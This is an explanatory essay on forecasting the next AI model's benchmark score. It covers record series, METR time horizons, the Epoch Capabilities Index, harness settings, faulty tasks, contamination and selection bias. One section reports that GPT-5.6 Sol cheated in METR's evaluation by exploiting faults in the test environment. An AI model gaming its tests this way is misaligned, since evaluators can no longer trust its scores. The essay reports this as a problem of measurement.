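# Forecasting the next AI model from the current record score

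## What a record score is and what is forecast from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A model is a trained system that a company releases under a name and version number, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The record score on a benchmark, also called the state of the art, is the best result published by a given date. The model that achieved it is the record holder.

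People forecast the next model's score by taking the latest record or by extending a line through it and earlier records. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, did this with their own estimates of model capability and called the result a "naive forecast". The name is about right, since the forecast uses only past scores and their dates.

### How tasks become a score, and scores a record

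The simplest scoring rule counts successes. If a benchmark has 200 problems and a model solves 130, it scores 65%. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers run it in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets how many attempts it gets. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the word "scaffold" for much the same thing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates as it tests new models, says that staff first choose a scaffold using a small practice set of tasks and fix any spurious failures. Only then do they launch six independent runs on each task of the real test.

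A published score therefore describes a model in a particular harness at a particular setting, and the setting can matter a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, a news report from July 2026, gives results from the testing firm Vals.ai for Claude Opus 5 at five levels of "reasoning effort" (roughly, how much the model works through before it answers). The model's score on a programming benchmark varied by thirteen points across these levels: 76.7% at the lowest, 89.8% at the middle one and 88.4% at the highest.

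A record series lists models in order of release, rather than from best to worst as a leaderboard does, and keeps only the scores that beat every earlier score. If five models come out one after another and score 40, 55, 48, 61 and 58, the records are 40, 55 and 61. The models that set a record when released make up the frontier. The series can only go up, so if the next ten models all score below 61, the record stays at 61.

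A new model can score below the current record even while the record line is rising. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes a record series for its own index of capability. In its data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June, and the next twenty models in the table, released up to mid-August, all scored below it. Using the record line to forecast each of those models' scores would have given too high a number all twenty times.

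### Percentages, time horizons and indexes

The most familiar measure is a percentage score on one benchmark, which cannot exceed 100. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another gain of that size is impossible because it would take the record to 101%.

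Benchmark scores lose their usefulness well before they reach 100%. Ho and colleagues explain that a very good model and an extremely good one can both score 100%, while a bad model and a terrible one can both score 0%, or 25% if they guess on four-option questions. Scores distinguish models only between these extremes, so a plot of score against ability is S-shaped, flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. A benchmark is saturated when the top models have reached the upper flat part and their scores no longer distinguish them. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. A straight line fitted to scores from the steep part will overestimate scores near the top, and one fitted to the early flat part would have failed to predict the steep rise.

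METR avoids the ceiling by scoring models in units of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. For example, a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes if it completes 96% of the tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, 80% of the 20-minute tasks, 50% of the one-hour tasks and 15% of the four-hour tasks. METR finds these horizons by fitting a curve to such results. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs, and METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

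A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, although METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on METR's first results, gives time horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. That is a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings. On an ordinary chart the early models would all lie flat along the bottom, so people plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same amount of space. A straight line on such a chart means a constant doubling time. Small differences in its slope matter more than they appear to. Starting from one hour, a time horizon that doubles every four months reaches eight hours after a year, while one that doubles every six months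 reaches four.

An index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and it can compare models that haven't taken the same tests. Suppose model P scored 90% on an easy test, model Q scored 40% on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, but model R took both tests, scoring 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. P matched R on the easy test and Q beat R on the hard one, so Q is probably the stronger model despite its lower percentage. The ECI makes such comparisons for all its models at once with an item response model, a formula from educational testing that estimates every test-taker's ability and every test's difficulty together.

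The resulting scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, there is no maximum, and a value has meaning only in comparison with another. A model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same improvement on the index can raise a model's percentage score by different amounts on different tests. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model that moves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, so the record line on ARC-AGI would rise more than twice as fast.

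People disagree about whether ten points on the ECI always represent the same amount of ability. Epoch holds that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scale comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The objection seems right, but it matters little for a forecast of the next ECI record, which only requires the scale to stay consistent for a few months. It matters more when someone uses the slope to measure how fast AI is getting smarter.

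Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so old scores change. GPT-4 scores 126 in the September 2026 data and 122 in a November chart by Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's figures. Refitting can also change which models held the record. In July 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the ECI, followed by Claude Fable 5 and then Claude Opus 5. Epoch's September data puts Fable 5 first, Opus 5 second and Sol third, and by that data Sol never held the record. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, ranked Opus 5 first in July, Fable 5 second and Sol third. In Epoch's September data the three models are within 1.4 points of each other, and the 90% interval for each is about six points wide.

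### Three claims that people run together

Imagine a benchmark whose record has gone from 52% to 58% to 64% at intervals of four months. People draw at least three forecasts from a series like that, often in one breath:

1. The record on this benchmark will keep rising at this rate.
2. The next model will be better in general.
3. The next model will do a particular real job.

Suppose the benchmark consists of 500 short programming faults, each with an automatic check on the repair. Four months later a company releases a new model, Kestrel, which scores 70%, exactly on the line. The company had trained it heavily on short repairs of this kind. On other benchmarks, in mathematics, physics and the reading of long documents, Kestrel scores a few points below the previous record holder. A small firm then puts Kestrel in charge of its billing software. Most of the job is working out from annoyed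 emails which complaints are faults at all, asking the accounts department what an invoice should have looked like, and deciding what can wait. Kestrel settles three out of twenty complaints to the firm's satisfaction. The first claim was therefore correct to the nearest percentage point, but the other two were false.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their method, that developers can optimise a model for specific benchmarks without improving it across the board. Even a model that is better in general need not be better at everything, so the top-ranked model overall may not be the best one for a particular task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the ECI with 166 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind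 Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came second overall to Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but beat that model by 79 to 75 on a robotics test.

Inferring that a model can do a real job is a larger step still. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It compares models with people new to a project, such as freelancers, who lack an established employee's background. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. The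 most recent evidence is from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. That is one employer with one standard, but it is a fairly direct case of the second claim holding while the third fails. The reverse can also happen, since Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

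The first claim, by comparison, has a decent basis, at least for the ECI. Epoch finds that the record ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when it came out in early September 2026, and the line gave about 165 for that date, with a 90% range from 162 to 171. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Globaia's chart. The line gave about 168 for that date, and the score was near the top of the 90% range, which ended at roughly 174. This second comparison is rough because of the refits.

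Some people draw much larger conclusions from the same graph. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the ECI in a talk as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress". He used it to explain why he expects AI systems to improve "a lot faster than people expect" and society to change profoundly. He may well be right. The graph directly supports the first claim and, because the index is so broad, a fair part of the second. But changes to society depend on which jobs the systems can do, and he needs other evidence for that.

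These points determine the order of work. The forecaster first defines the target by choosing the model, the number to forecast and the date. The next step is to check how the tester obtained the record and how much of it may be luck, because a trend that starts from a fluke starts at the wrong level. The forecaster fits a line only after these checks. If the target and the record use different measures, the forecaster has to convert between them, which adds error. The forecaster then tests for a change of pace, since a line fitted across a change averages two rates and may match neither. Finally, the forecaster sets a range around the central figure, writes it down before the model is out, and scores it afterwards against the result.

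## Choosing the model and the quantity to forecast

Four developers released eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to a list that the technology website TecAdmin (2026) compiled from their announcements. The eight included new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, some cheaper models, and a version of Anthropic's flagship that only vetted organisations can use. A forecast about "the next model" made on 8 November could have meant any of them. It could also have meant the next model to set a record, a rival's model reaching the current record, or an unreleased model that a company was using internally. The current record is good evidence about only some of these.

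### The next record holder

The next record holder from any developer will, by definition, score above the current record. The forecaster still has to estimate the size of the increase, the date and the developer. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the ECI record rose twelve times between September 2024 and June 2026. The smallest increase was 0.3 points (GPT-5 Pro over GPT-5), the largest was 6.0 (o1 over o1-mini) and the median was 2.2. With no other information, the current record plus about two points is a reasonable first guess.

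Epoch AI's July 2026 analysis is useful for forecasting the date. Epoch took every model that beat all earlier ones on the ECI and counted the days until the next such model came out. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 leading models up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. A record has therefore usually fallen within two months, but Claude Fable 5 kept its record for at least twelve weeks.

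The count treats any increase as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points in the September data, where each model's 90% interval is more than six points wide. Epoch notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The September table also lists 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the lead passed to a different developer only nine times. Always guessing that the current record holder's developer would set the next record would have been right eight times out of 17, while always guessing OpenAI would have been right 12 times. Choosing OpenAI benefits from hindsight, but the result suggests that how often a developer releases top models matters more than whether it holds the record today.

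The company holding the record did somewhat better after September 2024, keeping the lead in seven of twelve cases, because OpenAI twice set four records in a row. Google ended the first run with Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic ended the second with Fable 5. The lead has since gone back to OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra and then to Anthropic with Fable 5.2. Globaia counts twelve changes in the leading company since GPT-4. A forecaster who knows only which company holds the record should give it roughly an even chance of setting the next one.

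### The same developer's next release

The next model from the record holder's developer can score far below the record. GPT-5.5 Pro set the ECI record at 161.7 in April 2026. OpenAI's next model in Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Instant, came twelve days later and scored 143.6. After Fable 5 set its record of 162.5, Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 155.9. Developers sell models in tiers, and both of these models belonged to lower tiers than the record holders.

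A better baseline is the previous model in the same tier. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, scored 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. But its more natural predecessor was the ordinary GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, so it gained 2.4 points. A forecaster who started from the record would have used a baseline three points too high. Even within a tier, a new model may not score higher than its predecessor. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

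For a cheaper model in the same family, an older record is often the better guide. GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its generation, scored 158.9 in July 2026, about the same as GPT-5.5 eleven weeks earlier. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest, matched the record that GPT-5.3 Codex had set five months earlier. The delay varies a lot. GPT-5.5 Instant scored at a level that the record had passed 13 months before, while Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, came within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI after only six weeks.

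The model a developer describes as its most capable may not be the one that scores highest. Google calls Gemini 4 Carbon its most capable reasoning model and says Gemini 4 Neon offers similar quality at higher speed. Neon came out eight days after Carbon, scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index, and cost about 17% less per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Rivals catching up

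The current record is most useful for forecasting how soon other developers will match it. The record holder has already shown that the score is possible, so the forecaster only has to estimate the delay, and past delays give some idea of its length.

Epoch AI measured this delay for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, relative to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index to each sample. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older record holder in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025.

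The 5% rule is lenient because it can count an open model as level with an old record holder even if the open model scores lower in 19 samples out of 20. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher published score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. This is closer to six months than to the lag under the 5% rule, so six months is the safer number for a question that depends on published scores.

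One later release gives a rough check of the method. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.2 on 5 February 2026, and a six-month lag would put an open model at that level in early August. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, and promised the weights for the end of the month. This is a good result for the method, but it is a single case and the scores come from a later refit of the index.

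The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first test used 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

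The second test used simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. Overall, AISI estimated GLM-5.2's lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

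AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later results support this warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at attacking software. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on the cyber version of the ECI.

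A model can lag by a short time and still be much less capable than the best models available that day. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models, which doesn't contradict AISI's comparison with older ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the distinction explicit using the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 was already at 60.

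The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. A plausible reason, which Epoch AI suggests, is that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. A forecaster whose question uses a private test should therefore allow a longer delay. The range should be wide in any case, because Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by anywhere from four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

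### Why a successor can leave the trend

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, can be a poor guide to a model's score because developers change how they train their models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who knew this in advance and assumed that more compute makes a better model would have predicted a lower score for GPT-5. It scored 150.0 on the ECI, while GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, scored 137.6. One likely reason is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and GPT-4.5 is not. Compute is a poor guide across companies too. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored about three points lower. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative.

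The developer may also decide not to release the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. TecAdmin gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra. A question about GPT-6.1 Astra's public score would have had no answer, while a question about the next Astra model would have resolved in November with GPT-6.2 Astra.

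Cases like this also mean that the public record is at most a lower bound on the best existing model's score, since a company may already have a better model that it hasn't released. Outsiders can't tell how much better such a model is unless its developer publishes measurements of it. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, and that its lag estimate may therefore be too short.

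Safeguards can make the public version of a model weaker than the underlying model. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations can use it. The two could score quite differently on a hacking test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system sent requests it flagged as unsafe to an older Claude model, which produced about 4% of the output. Fable 5.1's score, the highest that Artificial Analysis had measured, therefore came partly from the older model.

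Finally, a developer can use an improvement to lower the price. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI claims it does better on a test of professional work with 22% fewer output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces). A forecast of only the top score would miss both the lower price and the lower token use.

### Writing a question that can be settled

In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Fable 5 had taken the ECI record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In the data behind Epoch AI's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. By September Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Both reversals came from refits, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven new benchmarks added to the index in early July alone. The question "Does Anthropic have the top model on the ECI?" would have resolved as yes in June, no in July and yes in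 September.

A question about the record score would have been much more stable, since it moved only from 161 to 162.5. Scores are usually better to forecast than dates when the top models are close together. Dates suit questions about followers, but an error in points can become a large error in time. The 90% range from Epoch's trend for early September was nine points wide, or almost eight months of progress at 14 points a year.

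The template below contains an example for the next record on the ECI.

| Field | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The number and its unit | Highest ECI score, using the central estimate |
| Version | The edition of the benchmark or index | General ECI, as published on the closing date |
| Harness | Tools, attempts and reasoning setting | Epoch's single score per model, whatever the setting |
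| Eligible models | Developers, tiers and type of release | Any developer; on general sale by 31 January 2027 |
| Date | When the question closes | 28 February 2027 |
| Source | The page that decides the answer | Epoch's data table, with a saved copy |

The example leaves a month between the last eligible release and the closing date because Epoch AI scores a model only once it has at least four benchmark results. The question should also include a rule for a strong new model that has no score by the closing date, and the simplest rule is to leave that model out.

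For the other targets, the main change is to the row on eligible models. A question about a successor could specify "the first model that OpenAI presents as the replacement for GPT-6.2 Astra", and should become void if no such model is on sale by the cutoff. Relying on names alone is risky. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, complains that Google's naming system makes no sense. Once a model is out, it is safer to use the identifier that programmers use to call it. For followers, the question should be when an open-weight model will score at least as high as GPT-6 Astra in the same edition of the index. With a fixed score of 166 instead, the next refit could change the answer.

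## Checking how the record score was obtained and how much of it is luck

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle benchmarks, published two scores for it on the same set of games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. A forecaster who starts from the wrong score will be about 37 points off before extrapolating. Even under the right test conditions, a record score is probably a little too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements.

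### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the two scores to two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so they still fit in memory.

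| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than without the adapter at maximum effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost no difference in the other.

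TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, soon unfairly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an enormous gain, but unlike 99.9%, it leaves room for further records.

OpenAI had already shown how much the harness mattered for the older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. It argues that the second setup is closer to what customers use, because the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. ARC Prize argues that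 the Standard harness's shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a future general AI should be able to cope with it.

Both arguments are reasonable, but a forecaster doesn't have to settle them, because either harness works if the whole series uses it. A forecaster can collect earlier scores only from the harness named in the forecast question, even if that leaves a short series. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one. Scores from custom harnesses also need to be labeled and kept separate. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the benchmark but completed all of the benchmark's levels in a harness made by Nvidia.

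The published settings are often too sparse to allow this check. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. Epoch attributed the difference to evaluation settings but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt or how much randomness they allowed in the answers. When the settings are missing, it is safer to treat a developer's scores and independent scores as two separate series.

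### Cheating

Some models raise their scores by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids, both of which METR counts as cheating. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

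METR's standard method is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of rule can change the result by about a year and a half of progress.

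Each of the three rules has a drawback. Marking the attempts as failures probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding a fault in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

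11.3 hours is the least bad choice for a trend line because it follows METR's standard rule. A forecaster should then fit the line again without Sol and see whether the forecast changes much. The forecaster should also check whether the tester looked for cheating at all, and whether the prompts changed between models, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

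### Faulty tasks

A benchmark with broken tasks can have a ceiling well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, each with automatic tests that check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the repair, so many correct repairs failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description did not mention.

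The 59.4% of the 138 audited problems amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be about 84%. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and at that pace it would have passed 84% in about three more months. A forecaster who extended the trend further would have been predicting scores that a model might never reach legitimately. The audit also suggests that the record could have slowed because of the test rather than the models.

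OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. By July 2026, when OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

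On SWE-bench Pro, strict tests and vague descriptions made correct solutions fail, but some tests checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. Even by the lower count of faults, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes came on broken tasks. Adding a fixed number of points can't correct such a score, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out and their balance may differ from model to model.

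Record scores can rise when the tester corrects errors in the benchmark, as happened with FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced in May 2026, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share of problems with fatal errors as 42%. Epoch AI found that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed much the same.

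A line that joins old scores to new ones would therefore show a jump in June 2026 that doesn't reflect any improvement in the models. The forecaster should look for a changelog, note the version beside every score, and start the series again at each correction unless the tester has rerun the older models. Where reruns are missing, the forecaster can make a rough conversion. For the ECI, Epoch rescales benchmarks with a known error rate so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. If 40% of the problems are faulty, the maximum is 60%, and a raw score of 30% becomes 50%. The conversion assumes that models fail every faulty problem, which the SWE-bench Pro audit gives some reason to doubt.

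### Exposure to the test problems

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible, which is another reason the 84% ceiling on SWE-bench Verified wasn't a firm limit. In one task, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the detail from the software's later release notes.

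To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question another OpenAI model, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. For certain problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original human repair or specific wording from the problem statement, which means that it had seen them in training. OpenAI has evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't say how many points this added to any model's score.

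Whether to adjust a record score because the model may have seen the test problems in training depends on what is being forecast. The next model will probably have had the same exposure, so a forecast of the next record on the same public benchmark needs no adjustment. As a guide to performance on a fresh test, though, the exposed score is too high by an unknown amount. The simplest check is when the problems became public and whether the tester holds a private set. If the model does much better on the public part, exposure is one possible cause, but the public problems may just be easier.

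Keeping problems private reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. FrontierMath's problems are almost all unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But if an OpenAI model holds the FrontierMath record, its score on the problems OpenAI hasn't seen would be stronger evidence than its overall score.

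### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose which results to announce, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that they may pick ones that make a model look better, which could bias an index built only from their reports. Epoch therefore also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results regardless of how well a model scores. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks now in the ECI rely on developer-reported scores, and most of those are older tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

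GPT-6 Astra shows how much the selection of benchmarks can matter. OpenAI announced the model with scores of 98% to 100% on three benchmarks and described all three as saturated. Artificial Analysis ran its own broader set of tests at the time and gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced. TNW reports gains on some of those tests and losses on others, including long-context reasoning and scientific programming. The ECI, which mostly uses independent results, ranked Astra first. So OpenAI was right about a new record, but its announcement gave little sign of where the model had got worse.

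Published numbers can also change after the launch. TNW reports that a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score OpenAI listed for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered the innocent explanation that model versions, settings and grading are still changing in the last hours before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, however, objected to companies rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves.

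A forecaster can't tell from outside which explanation is correct, but can save a dated copy of the page and prefer results from testers who had no stake in them. It also helps to compare the benchmarks in the new announcement with those in the previous one. If the company no longer reports a test, its model's score may have fallen, or the company may have dropped the test because it was saturated or faulty.

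### Why the top score is usually too high

A record score that passes all these checks still contains measurement error, partly because the benchmark has a limited number of tasks. On a benchmark of n tasks, a score of p has a standard error of roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each problem is worth 2.4 points and a score of 88% has a standard error of about five points. A score of 80% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 1.8 points.

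This formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, which makes sense for a claim about general mathematical ability. The error is smaller for a prediction of the same model's score on another run of the same 41 problems, because it comes only from variation between runs. Repeated runs measure that variation directly.

Errors of this kind average out for a model chosen in advance, but they tend to inflate the top score in a table. Suppose ten models all have a true ability of 150 on some index, and a test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of ten such draws is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 2.3 points, so the expected top score is about 152.3. If someone tested the top model again, its expected score would be 150.

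This is selection bias, which statisticians also call the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of models and in direct proportion to the measurement error:

| Equally good models tested | Expected top score, error of 1.5 | Expected top score, error of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150.8 | 151.7 |
| 5 | 151.7 | 153.5 |
| 10 | 152.3 | 154.6 |
| 20 | 152.8 | 155.6 |
| 50 | 153.4 | 156.7 |

The record on the ECI typically rises by 2.2 points at a time. If ten models are equally good and their scores have an error of 1.5 points, luck alone produces a lead that large. The record can also rise without the models getting better, because more of them have taken the test.

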